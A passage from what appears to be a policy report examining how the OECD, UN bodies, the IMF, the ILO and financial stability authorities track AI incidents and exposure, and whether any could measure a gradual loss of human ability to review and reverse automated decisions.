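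Press attention can raise the count even when every classification is correct. Suppose AI systems seriously harm 1,000 people in a country each year. In the first year, newspapers report 50 of these cases, and each produces one entry. A scandal then makes editors more interested, and newspapers report 80 cases the next year. Ten of those stay in the news for longer than four days and produce a second entry each. The count rises by 80%, from 50 to 90, while the amount of harm stays the same.

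One remedy is to divide incidents by all news events about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation by the monitor's developers, found that the number of incidents was rising but their share was stable. By late October the monitor's front page described the share as falling. But the share also depends on how much other AI news there is. If incidents doubled from 50 to 100 while all AI news events tripled from 5,000 to 15,000, the share would fall from 1% to 0.67%, even though harm might have doubled.

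Comparing countries is also risky, because news coverage of AI risks varies with the country and the outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines this variation. A country whose free press investigates AI may appear to have more dangerous AI than one whose newspapers avoid the subject.

The entries are more useful as leads than as a measure of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and tracks which themes gain or lose coverage. A regulator could use a new cluster of stories to decide where to investigate.

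### How the AI Incident Database differs

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, also relies mainly on the press but gives people more of the work.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Software that scans the news daily | People who submit reports |
| Who decides what counts | AI models | Human reviewers |
| How it handles repeat coverage | An AI model compares summaries | It combines reports of the same event into one incident |
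| Main weakness | Duplicates and odd classifications | Cases that nobody submits |

Human reviewers would probably have caught the PHP duplicates, but they cannot correct for incidents that journalists don't cover. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of those to the database.

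In January 2026 Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and colleagues released a tool that uses a language model to sort the database by type and severity of harm. It showed that reports of scams and other malicious uses had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. The fall could mean that automated decisions had become fairer, or that news outlets were covering deepfakes instead of discrimination.

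### A common form for reporting incidents

The OECD also wants authorities in different countries to describe incidents in the same way. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) takes 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including both incident trackers, and reduces them to 29. Seven are compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

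Some answers on the form would be relevant to human influence. The form lists "overreliance" as a possible connection between an AI system and an incident, and includes an optional question about how far the system could act without a person. It has no question about whether the person affected could appeal, or whether staff could have done the work without the system. A country could add both questions, because the framework allows authorities to adapt the form and make more questions compulsory.

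Requiring details about the reporter may discourage some of the best witnesses. A benefits officer who believed that colleagues were approving the software's decisions without reading them would have to give their own role, email address and employer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and follow-up as separate design choices. The OECD's framework standardises the report and leaves enforcement and follow-up to governments.

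The framework is not binding, and Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test it. The OECD planned to test the framework itself by letting people submit incidents directly to the monitor. In December 2026, 21 months after the framework appeared, the OECD was still developing that submission process.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies adopted it. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025 and received 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of them and found that organisations identified and evaluated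 risks in very different ways, which makes their answers difficult to compare.

A simpler second version followed in May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use them, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD published 35 reports in October and November, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. At the end of November, the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but was not yet on the list of published reports, and neither Meta nor xAI was listed by name.

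Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they do not verify what organisations write. They may remove an organisation from the list if its report proves inaccurate, but someone else would have to discover the inaccuracy first.

The new reports from organisations that use AI are the most promising for monitoring human influence. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, has submitted one, and its passengers and staff deal with it rather than with the maker of a model. If the form included a question for every such organisation about how often its employees reversed automated decisions, readers could compare the answers and press for an explanation when a figure fell.

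### Capability is not delegation

The OECD's AI capability indicators, introduced as a trial version, rate AI against human abilities on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, such as language, problem-solving and social interaction. A monitor could take a higher score as a warning that organisations may soon be able to hand over more work to AI. But the scores describe the technology rather than its use, so they would not show whether a country had kept its human caseworkers or dismissed them all.

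### Why a slow loss leaves few entries

Suppose a benefits office employs 20 people who can overturn its software's decisions. It doesn't replace those who leave, and after ten years none remain. The loss has no single date, and no claimant can show that any one departure denied them a fair hearing. Journalists may have nothing to report until the software makes a shocking mistake. The monitor would then record the mistake, but not the ten years of departures that left nobody able to correct it.

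The OECD's definition of an incident is broader than this in principle, because it includes a "circumstance" or a "series of events". But the loss would still have to cause one of the listed harms, and the monitor would need a news story to find it. In October 2026 the monitor logged an incident when Barclays announced about 5,000 job cuts and attributed them mainly to AI. A bank that cut the same number of jobs over a decade by not filling vacancies would probably never appear.

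Some entries do concern people's ability to contest what AI systems do. That same month the monitor recorded that Meta's automated moderation had removed at least 31 legitimate election posts by the Brazilian newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo. The newspaper went to court and demanded human review of future removals. A small shop without the newspaper's lawyers and large readership would be much less likely to have its case recorded. Mylius made a similar point to Booth about the erosion of rights, which he considers less obvious in any one incident but significant in total.

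The monitor also labels many entries with the AI system's level of autonomy. A growing share of cases with no person involved could be an early sign that people are delegating more decisions to AI. But the label is weak evidence, because an AI model infers it from three news articles and the monitor covers only cases in which something went wrong or might have. Measuring human influence would require the total number of decisions a system made, the number that people challenged and the number of challenges that succeeded. Agencies and companies hold these records, and the OECD has no power to demand them.

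### Where the OECD could help

The OECD is better placed to set definitions that others use. It defines AI systems as varying in their "levels of autonomy", and the Irish business survey uses almost the same phrase. The OECD also publishes model surveys on business technology that national statistical offices can adapt. It could publish a similar one on human review, which might count a decision as reviewed only if an official had read the file and had the authority to change the result. A government that later loosened this definition would visibly depart from an international standard.

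The OECD can also embarrass governments by comparing them. Germany's poor results in the OECD's PISA school tests in 2001 led to a long public debate and education reforms. A table showing how often citizens in each country get automated decisions overturned might have a similar effect. But PISA works because governments agree to test their pupils, and governments with the most to hide could refuse to supply figures on automated decisions.

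Any such comparison would also exclude China unless it chose to take part. The incident monitor does include Chinese cases, such as a fatal crash in October 2026 of a car with AI driving features, because it scans the world's press. But press reports cannot show how often Chinese officials overrule their software. The UN might be better placed to ask China for this information, because China is a member, although the UN's new scientific panel on AI consists of individual experts, not states.

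## What do the IMF, the ILO, the World Bank and the United Nations track?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Bank and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, study how AI may affect countries and jobs. All four belong to the UN system and, unlike the OECD, have China as a member. Their main indicators estimate how ready a country is to use AI, or how much of a job AI could do. These indicators don't measure whether people can still contest or reverse AI systems' decisions, and a UN panel of 40 scientists concluded in July 2026 that nobody yet had a good way to measure human oversight.

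### The IMF's measure of preparedness

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, released in 2024, scores 174 economies from 0 to 1. IMF staff take existing statistics from several international organisations and sort them under four headings: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. They convert the statistics to a common scale and average them, giving each heading equal weight. Singapore scored highest, at about 0.8, and low-income countries averaged about 0.32.

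The heading closest to human influence is regulation and ethics, but it mostly reflects how effective a government is in general and how well its laws suit digital business. A government could raise its overall score by moving public services online, even if it closed the offices where people used to dispute decisions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's group of 40 scientists, makes a broader criticism of how countries measure their capacity to govern AI. Standard frameworks count inputs, such as investment, training programmes and institutions. The panel argues that using AI also affects capacity, because it can erode people's skills and encourage them to rely on it too much. If a benefits office trained all its staff and bought excellent software, an index of inputs would record both, but it would not show whether the staff could still assess a claim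 without the software five years later.

### How the ILO scores a job

The ILO estimates how many of the tasks in each occupation generative AI could carry out. For its first index, in 2023, it relied on an AI model to score the tasks. The 2025 revision brought in human judgment:

1. Researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far generative AI could do particular tasks in their field.
2. Experts reviewed the answers and discussed the scores they disagreed on.
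3. An AI model used these judgments to score the rest of the nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's detailed list of occupations, from 0 (AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do all of it).
4. The researchers applied the results to the international list of occupations. They calculated each occupation's average score and how much its tasks differed from one another, and used both to assign it to a category.

There are four categories of exposure, and two more for occupations with little or none. The highest is for occupations, such as data entry clerk, whose scores have a high average and vary little, which means AI could do nearly all of the work. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

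| Task of a data entry clerk | Score |
|---|---|
| Register incoming forms | 0.65 |
| Type their contents into a database | 0.75 |
| Check the entries and correct mistakes | 0.65 |
| Move data between systems | 0.75 |

The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation, a measure of variation, is only 0.05, so the job goes into the highest category. If clerks also visited people at home to collect missing information, and that task scored 0.15, the average would fall to 0.59 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.22. The job would then probably drop to the next category, because a person would still have to do part of it.

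By this method, about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest category. The share in the highest category is 4.7% for women and 2.4% for men, mainly because more women do clerical work.

The average weights every task equally, which seriously limits its use for measuring influence. If one of a benefits officer's ten tasks is overturning wrong decisions, handing that task to software changes the job's score no more than handing over the filing would. The scores are also based on a Polish list of tasks, which may describe a clerk's work in Warsaw better than in Lagos.

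The IMF estimates that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. It separates jobs that AI would probably support from those it might replace, partly by looking at how much responsibility a job carries and how serious its mistakes are. It classes judges as highly exposed but likely to keep their role, because societies would presumably want a person to decide. That forecast is reasonable, but a monitor would have to check whether it was still true, and couldn't do so with an index that assumes it.

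### Poorer countries

Exposure looks lower in poorer countries because fewer people there do office work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, ILO and World Bank evidence for Latin America shows that exposure is concentrated among urban, educated workers with formal jobs. The two organisations combined scores for occupations with household surveys and data on who uses digital technology at work. They found that in close to half of the jobs that generative AI could make more productive, workers lacked the technology needed to benefit from it.

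The World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress covers what countries need before they can use AI: internet connections, computing power, suitable local data and skills. These are sensible things to track for development, but they provide little information about who controls the AI once it is in use. The UN panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Better internet connections could make that dependence grow faster.

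UNESCO's readiness assessment, introduced in 2023, is a long questionnaire with no overall score. Local experts work with the government to answer questions about a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technology, and the result is a report with recommendations. This format makes it the easiest of these tools to adapt. UNESCO could ask which public bodies let software decide claims and how many claimants won an appeal. But governments choose whether to take part, and UNESCO would have to repeat the same questions every few years to detect slow change.

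### Why exposure and preparedness can mislead

Exposure describes what AI could do, and preparedness describes how easily a country could put it to use. Neither has to move with human influence. Consider two hypothetical countries:

- **Country A** has good infrastructure and many office workers, so it scores high on both. Its benefits agency uses AI for most claims but keeps 200 officers who can overturn a decision, and they do so regularly.
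- **Country B** scores low on both. Its only benefits agency buys a foreign system, dismisses its few caseworkers and has no one left who can change the outcome.

People have lost more influence in country B, although both indices would direct attention to country A. Exposure can also rise as soon as a company releases a better model, before anyone has lost influence or delegated a decision. The indices are still useful for deciding where to look next. A monitor could use the ILO's scores to pick occupations in which people make decisions about others, then find out what has happened to those decisions.

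### How the UN appointed its scientific panel

An advisory body set up by the UN secretary-general recommended a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and member states agreed that month to create one, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest.

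The secretary-general chose 40 nominees for the AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. When the General Assembly voted on them on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel.

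The panel's mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, which is broad enough to include human influence. But it excludes military uses, so the panel may not examine the replacement of human soldiers, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

The panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help to draft their reports answer to them on substance. Funding is a weaker point, because the UN provides support only from existing resources and the panel otherwise depends on voluntary contributions. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at a review in its session beginning in September 2027.

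The panel has no power to demand data. Its task is to synthesise existing research, so if nobody has studied how often officials overrule software, it can only report that the evidence is missing.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It concludes that no one has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. A monitor of human influence would need to count similar things. The panel adds that a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve results, even by checking every step. It would assign people to tasks that involve great uncertainty, ethical judgment or a lot of context, and to tasks that can't be checked automatically.

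It also recommends that evaluators examine the whole system in use, including its users, and not just the model. By that standard, a test of a benefits system would have to include the officers who approve its decisions.

The panel finds the evidence on labour too thin for a clear conclusion. One American study found that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast to suggest that institutions matter as well as technology. It also cites a model in which AI eventually automates everything. In that model, once AI does about 80% of tasks, labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero, while output rises roughly tenfold. This is only one scenario, but it resembles the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

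The panel lists autonomy among the subjects it can't yet draw confident conclusions about. Existing studies offer snapshots, such as documented harms and figures on how long people use a product, but they don't show how effects on individuals build up into effects on society. The panel also argues that the economic and social effects of AI will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access. There is no common standard for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy.

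The panel's process probably makes its findings cautious. According to a United Nations transcript of the report's launch, Maria Ressa, a journalist and one of the panel's two chairs, told reporters that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was the minimum on which all members agreed. That agreement gives its warnings extra weight. But evidence of a slow loss of human influence is scarce and opinions about it differ, so a report written this way could understate the risk for years.

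### Can the panel tell governments what to do?

The panel's terms call for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out policy recommendations. At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new AI models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the other chair, replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence.

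The line between findings and recommendations is not always clear. The report describes a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it as the most urgent change required, and states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer products. The panel could therefore probably state that a country had no means of detecting a loss of human influence, but it could not tell the country to create one.

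Secretary-General António Guterres was under no such restriction, and he made a political argument that was not one of the panel's findings. He warned in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome.

### What happened in Geneva

The panel presented its report on 6 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reports that the delegations discussed the findings in four groups of topics.

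The meeting formally produced a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE lists its recurring themes as the gap between countries in access to AI, the need for skills and computing power, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. Much of this closely follows the panel's report, including its argument that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. CADE's list does not include the panel's point about measuring human oversight. The chairs' summary doesn't commit any government to act, and the panel's terms don't require anyone to reply to its findings.

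The next dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, could achieve more. Its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance, which will inform the UN's later review of its digital policies. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, and the panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. A group of governments could then ask for regular evidence on human influence.

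### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, after an interim version described in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A General Assembly resolution | An agreement among countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit |
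| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts led by Bengio |
| Scope | All non-military AI, including its benefits | Risks from general-purpose AI |
| Policy recommendations | Its terms exclude them | It makes no specific ones |
| Human autonomy | Evidence still emerging, especially for society as a whole | A separate section, mainly on individuals |

The Safety Report says more about how relying on AI affects individuals, including people's tendency to accept automated advice without checking it and early signs that heavy use can weaken critical thinking. It cites a study of doctors in Poland who examined patients for growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have contributed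 to the fall. Still, it measured how well people did the work without the system, and a monitor could run similar checks on caseworkers or loan officers.

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a leader and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the dilemma that governments must act before the evidence is complete.

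### Could the IMF's country reviews carry AI indicators?

Unlike the UN panel, the IMF meets regularly with almost every government. Under Article IV of its founding treaty, each member must take part in reviews of its economy, usually once a year. IMF economists meet the finance ministry and the central bank, and often businesses and unions, then report to the IMF's board. Members must also supply the economic data the IMF needs for these reviews.

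Some measures of human influence would fit these reviews well. Kulveit and colleagues see governments' dependence on taxing people's work as a source of human influence. The IMF could track this dependence by reporting each year what share of a government's revenue comes from such taxes, alongside labour's share of GDP. If the tax share fell from 50% to 30% in a decade while AI companies' profits grew, the board would have a reason to discuss it. The IMF already receives much of the data, and the UN panel has raised the same concern about countries that rely on taxing labour.

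Appeals against automated decisions would be much harder to include, because the reviews are about economic stability and the treaty requires the IMF to respect members' domestic social and political policies. Members also don't have to provide information so detailed that it reveals the affairs of individual people or companies, so they could withhold most records of how a bank or an AI developer makes decisions.

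Governments must take part in a review, but they don't generally have to follow the advice, and they can object to publication. A government can still refuse to take part, as Argentina did for years before the IMF censured it. The IMF also faces political pressure over what it studies. In 2025 the US treasury secretary complained that it spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. The United States holds about 16% of the votes, more than any other member, so IMF staff would find it easier to defend an indicator of tax revenue than one of citizens' power over their government.

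## What can be copied from financial stability authorities?

Financial stability authorities examine banks, insurers and markets as a whole, much as the IMF examines a country's economy, because every firm in a financial system can look sound while the system grows fragile. Suppose ten banks each plan to raise cash in an emergency by selling the same kind of bond. A supervisor who checked the banks one at a time would approve all ten plans, because any one bank could sell without trouble. But if all ten sell on the same day, the price collapses and none of them raises the cash it expected.

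People's ability to take work back from AI systems could be fragile in the same way. Suppose 20 public agencies use software to decide claims, and each plans to hire 50 temporary caseworkers if the software fails. A country with 300 people who know the rules could supply any one agency, but if all 20 depend on the same supplier and its service stops, they will need 1,000. Someone would have to see all 20 plans together to notice the shortage.

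### Three bodies with different powers

The G20, a group of large economies, created the **Financial Stability Board** (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders, according to Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026). It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including China's. Its decisions are not binding, so it relies on persuading its members to act at home.

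The **European Systemic Risk Board** (ESRB) monitors the EU's financial system. Under its founding law, it can issue warnings about risks and recommendations on how to address them to the EU, a member state or a supervisor. Recipients don't have to respond to a warning, but they must respond to a recommendation by reporting what they have done or justifying doing nothing. The ESRB calls this form of comply or explain "act or explain". If it finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the member states' governments, but it cannot overrule the decision.

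The ESRB's rules make it cautious. It needs a two-thirds majority to publish a warning, and most of its voting members head national central banks, so they may have to vote on criticism of their own country. It normally receives aggregate data that does not identify individual firms, and it must give reasons when it requests data on a single firm.

The Bank of England's **Financial Policy Committee** (FPC) has the strongest powers of the three. It normally has 13 members, six of them from the Bank, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee*. It can make recommendations to Britain's two main financial regulators, which must comply or explain why they haven't. On some matters, including mortgage lending and how much banks borrow relative to their capital, it can order the regulators to act.

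An order from the FPC can apply to all regulated firms or to a category of them, but not to one named firm. The FPC can recommend a method and a timetable but cannot impose either, and it cannot make a regulator exceed its existing powers. A monitor of human influence with similar powers could require every benefits agency to offer appeals heard by a person, but would have no say over individual claims.

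### What the FSB tracks about AI

The Financial Stability Board (2024) warned that AI could increase firms' dependence on outside suppliers, make markets move together, and worsen cyber and model risks, and it called for closer monitoring. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examines its members' progress towards this, using 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

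Most of these supervisors collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Participation was usually voluntary, and only just over half of the supervisors that collected data published totals. Definitions also varied. For example, some banks report a modified supplier model as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Dependence on suppliers could therefore appear to fall only because banks had changed how they classify these models.

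The biggest gap is in data on the risk that AI systems at different firms react in the same way. Few authorities collected any, and direct measures such as stress test results were not available. There was also little evidence that AI had made markets move together. The FSB nevertheless suggests indicators, and a monitor of human influence could adapt some of them.

| FSB indicator | Use in finance | Possible version for human influence |
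|---|---|---|
| Number of firms using each common AI model | Shows whether many firms could make the same mistake at once | Number of public agencies whose decisions depend on each model |
| Time and cost of switching between AI services | Shows whether a firm could replace a supplier that failed | Time and cost of giving the work back to people |
| Degree of automated decision-making | Helps supervisors judge risks from faulty models | Share of decisions that a person can change, and how often anyone does |
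| Customer complaints | Give early signs of AI-driven fraud and disinformation | Complaints about decisions that nobody would reconsider |

The difference in the second row matters most. A bank that could switch AI suppliers in a day would do well on the FSB's indicator, even if none of its employees could still assess a loan.

The FSB also cites an academic study that found changes in trading volume and price movements during ChatGPT outages. Outages show how people cope without a system they normally use. A monitor could compare how many claims an agency processed before, during and after a failure of its software. This would be cheaper than a planned test, although a short outage may show little if staff can wait for the system to return.

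### Reliance on a few suppliers

Authorities have made the most progress in monitoring dependence on suppliers. The FSB divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It found that chips are the most concentrated layer and that cloud computing is also concentrated among a few global companies. Two banks can buy different AI applications and still depend on the same cloud company, and neither may have checked for this.

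Financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical work at the time. But few authorities assessed how critical these AI services were, and those that did generally relied on the firms' own judgement. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether firms could replace these services.

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have some of the best public data. The FSB reports these results from their surveys of financial firms:

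| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three suppliers' share of the AI model providers that firms named | 18% | 44% |

The three largest cloud suppliers had about three-quarters of the market in 2024. Firms rated only 16% of the AI uses implemented by third parties as highly important to their business, which is about one in 20 of all AI uses. The rating reflects importance to the firm, so a large bank may consider software that refuses a few hundred small loans unimportant, even though it decides whether the applicants get a loan.

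The 2024 survey also came closer to measuring human influence than the national statistical surveys do, because it asked how far AI systems made decisions. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Like the US Census Bureau's count of tasks, these figures don't account for how much each decision matters, and they don't show what happened when customers objected. Still, the survey shows that firms can tell a regulator who decides. The two bodies have since carried out a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the answers could be tracked over time if they keep the wording.

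Surveys in other countries also found heavy reliance on suppliers. In Switzerland, many smaller institutions got all their AI applications from outside, and over 90% of the firms that used AI in 2024 used chatbots from AI companies, according to the Financial Stability Board. Japan's regulator found that many firms used products from vendors. Some tried to limit their dependence by using open-source software.

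### How the work changed in 2026

AI agents received much more attention in 2026. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) published 12 draft practices for financial firms. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial respondents reported actively using agents. This includes the 29% of all respondents who were only running pilots.

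The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version that October. It says firms should decide in advance which risks require an agent to seek a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". Each year, a monitor could count the kinds of decision that require approval under firms' rules and check whether firms have removed any. However, the guidance is voluntary, and an employee who approves a payment protects the bank but does not necessarily give the customer a way to challenge it.

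Much of the other work concerned sudden shocks. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from advanced AI. Martin reports that Bailey called the cyber risk the most immediate concern and urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC examined in November how AI agents at different institutions could amplify market swings by responding to similar information. The UK AI institute studies the same danger.

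### What regulators can demand from technology suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally had power over banks but not over the technology companies that banks relied on. The EU and Britain have both tried to close this gap.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to regulators. The regulators combine the registers to see which suppliers the whole sector depends on, and EU supervisors then designate the most critical ones. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

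Supervisors can demand documents from a designated supplier, question its staff and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The supplier may reject their recommendations but must explain why within 60 days, and supervisors can make an inadequate answer public. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the service.

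The British regime is similar, but the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. Financial regulators can then demand information, commission outside experts to investigate a supplier and order it to change its practices. The rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers. Any regime whose powers depend on a minister's decision to use them has this weakness. Dependence on suppliers was still a concern in November 2026, when the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason for financial firms to avoid relying on a single provider, according to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

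The register of contracts is probably the part most worth copying. If every public agency had to record which AI systems it used, for which decisions and from which supplier, a monitor could see which agencies depended on the same systems or suppliers without having to ask the suppliers. The register could also record how many employees were able to do the work manually and when they had last done so. The financial registers don't include this, because regulators want to know whether the service will continue and care less about whether a person or a machine provides it.

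### Testing all the firms at once

Regular stress tests would also be useful. Central banks ask large banks to calculate their losses in the same imagined recession, which makes the results comparable. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England asked roughly 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, how each would respond to the same market shock. When it compared their answers, it found that some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them, which no single firm could have discovered from its own records.

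A monitor could run a similar exercise for public services. It might ask every agency to explain how it would handle a month of claims without its main AI system, naming the staff and contractors it would use. The monitor could then check whether several agencies were counting on the same people. A sample of agencies should also process some claims manually, because written plans can overstate what staff still know how to do. The exercise would take time away from real claimants, so running it every two or three years might be reasonable.

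Financial authorities also have a good way to deal with gaps in a monitor's coverage. A letter to Mark Carney, then governor, on the Bank of England's website describes how the Bank's Financial Policy Committee reviews the boundary of financial regulation each year and studies sectors outside the core banking system. A monitor of human influence could likewise publish an annual list of important decisions on which it had no data. Decisions by the security services would probably be on the list every year, but readers would at least know that the published figures excluded them.

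### A bank can be stable without its staff

The biggest difference is the mandate. The FPC's main task is to support the Bank of England's financial stability objective, according to *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024). A bank that replaced all its loan officers with accurate software might make fewer bad loans and become safer. A financial stability authority would have good reason to approve, even if rejected applicants could no longer find anyone to reconsider their case.

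The Financial Stability Board (FSB) noted in its 2024 report that AI could eventually change market structure and the wider economy, but it left those effects out of its 2025 report because their implications for financial stability were unclear. Labour's falling share of income, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, would interest the FSB mainly if it led to unpaid debts or a fall in markets.

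Financial authorities also know what they are trying to prevent. Banking crises involve failed banks, runs on deposits and lost output, and researchers can study hundreds of past cases. Regulators can estimate the losses in a severe recession and require banks to hold enough capital to survive them. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for human influence. For example, a fall in successful appeals against an AI system's decisions could mean that people have lost influence or that the system makes fewer mistakes.

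This is a stronger argument against letting a monitor issue orders than against having a monitor at all. The FSB suggests indicators for AI-driven market movements even though there is little evidence that such movements have happened. But the FPC can justify a limit on mortgages with evidence about past defaults, while a monitor that ordered agencies to keep a fixed number of human reviewers would have little evidence to support the number it chose.

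### The warnings before 2008

Financial stability reports existed before the crisis, and some of the warnings were good. At a conference of central bankers in 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued that financial innovation had encouraged firms to take hidden risks. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, repeatedly warned about rapid growth in credit. The Bank of England noted that British banks were relying more on money borrowed in markets and less on customers' deposits. But it no longer supervised banks and could not make them change. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on market borrowing, suffered a run.

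EU lawmakers later blamed the lack of follow-up, writing in the preamble to the ESRB's founding law (reproduced on the legal site Lexploria) that the earlier system had "no mechanism" to ensure that authorities turned warnings into action. The duty to act or explain was partly a response to this.

Weak follow-up was only part of the problem, because some watchdogs gave reassurance when a warning was needed. In April 2006 the IMF's financial stability report argued that banks had made the system more resilient by passing credit risk to a wider range of investors. The investments used to pass on that risk later helped to spread the crisis. A legal duty to respond to the report would have achieved little, because its conclusion was wrong. A monitor of human influence could make a similar mistake if its staff, its advisers and the ministries it studied all believed that AI was improving public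 services. It could reduce this risk by paying outside critics to challenge its assessments and publishing their responses.

### Have warnings worked better since?

Financial stability authorities have had mixed results since the crisis. The FPC's clearest success is probably on mortgages. In 2014 it recommended that regulators limit loans of at least 4.5 times a borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new mortgages, and they did so within months. In 2025 it let individual lenders exceed the limit as long as the total across the industry stayed near 15%. The FPC could allow this because it had data on the whole market.

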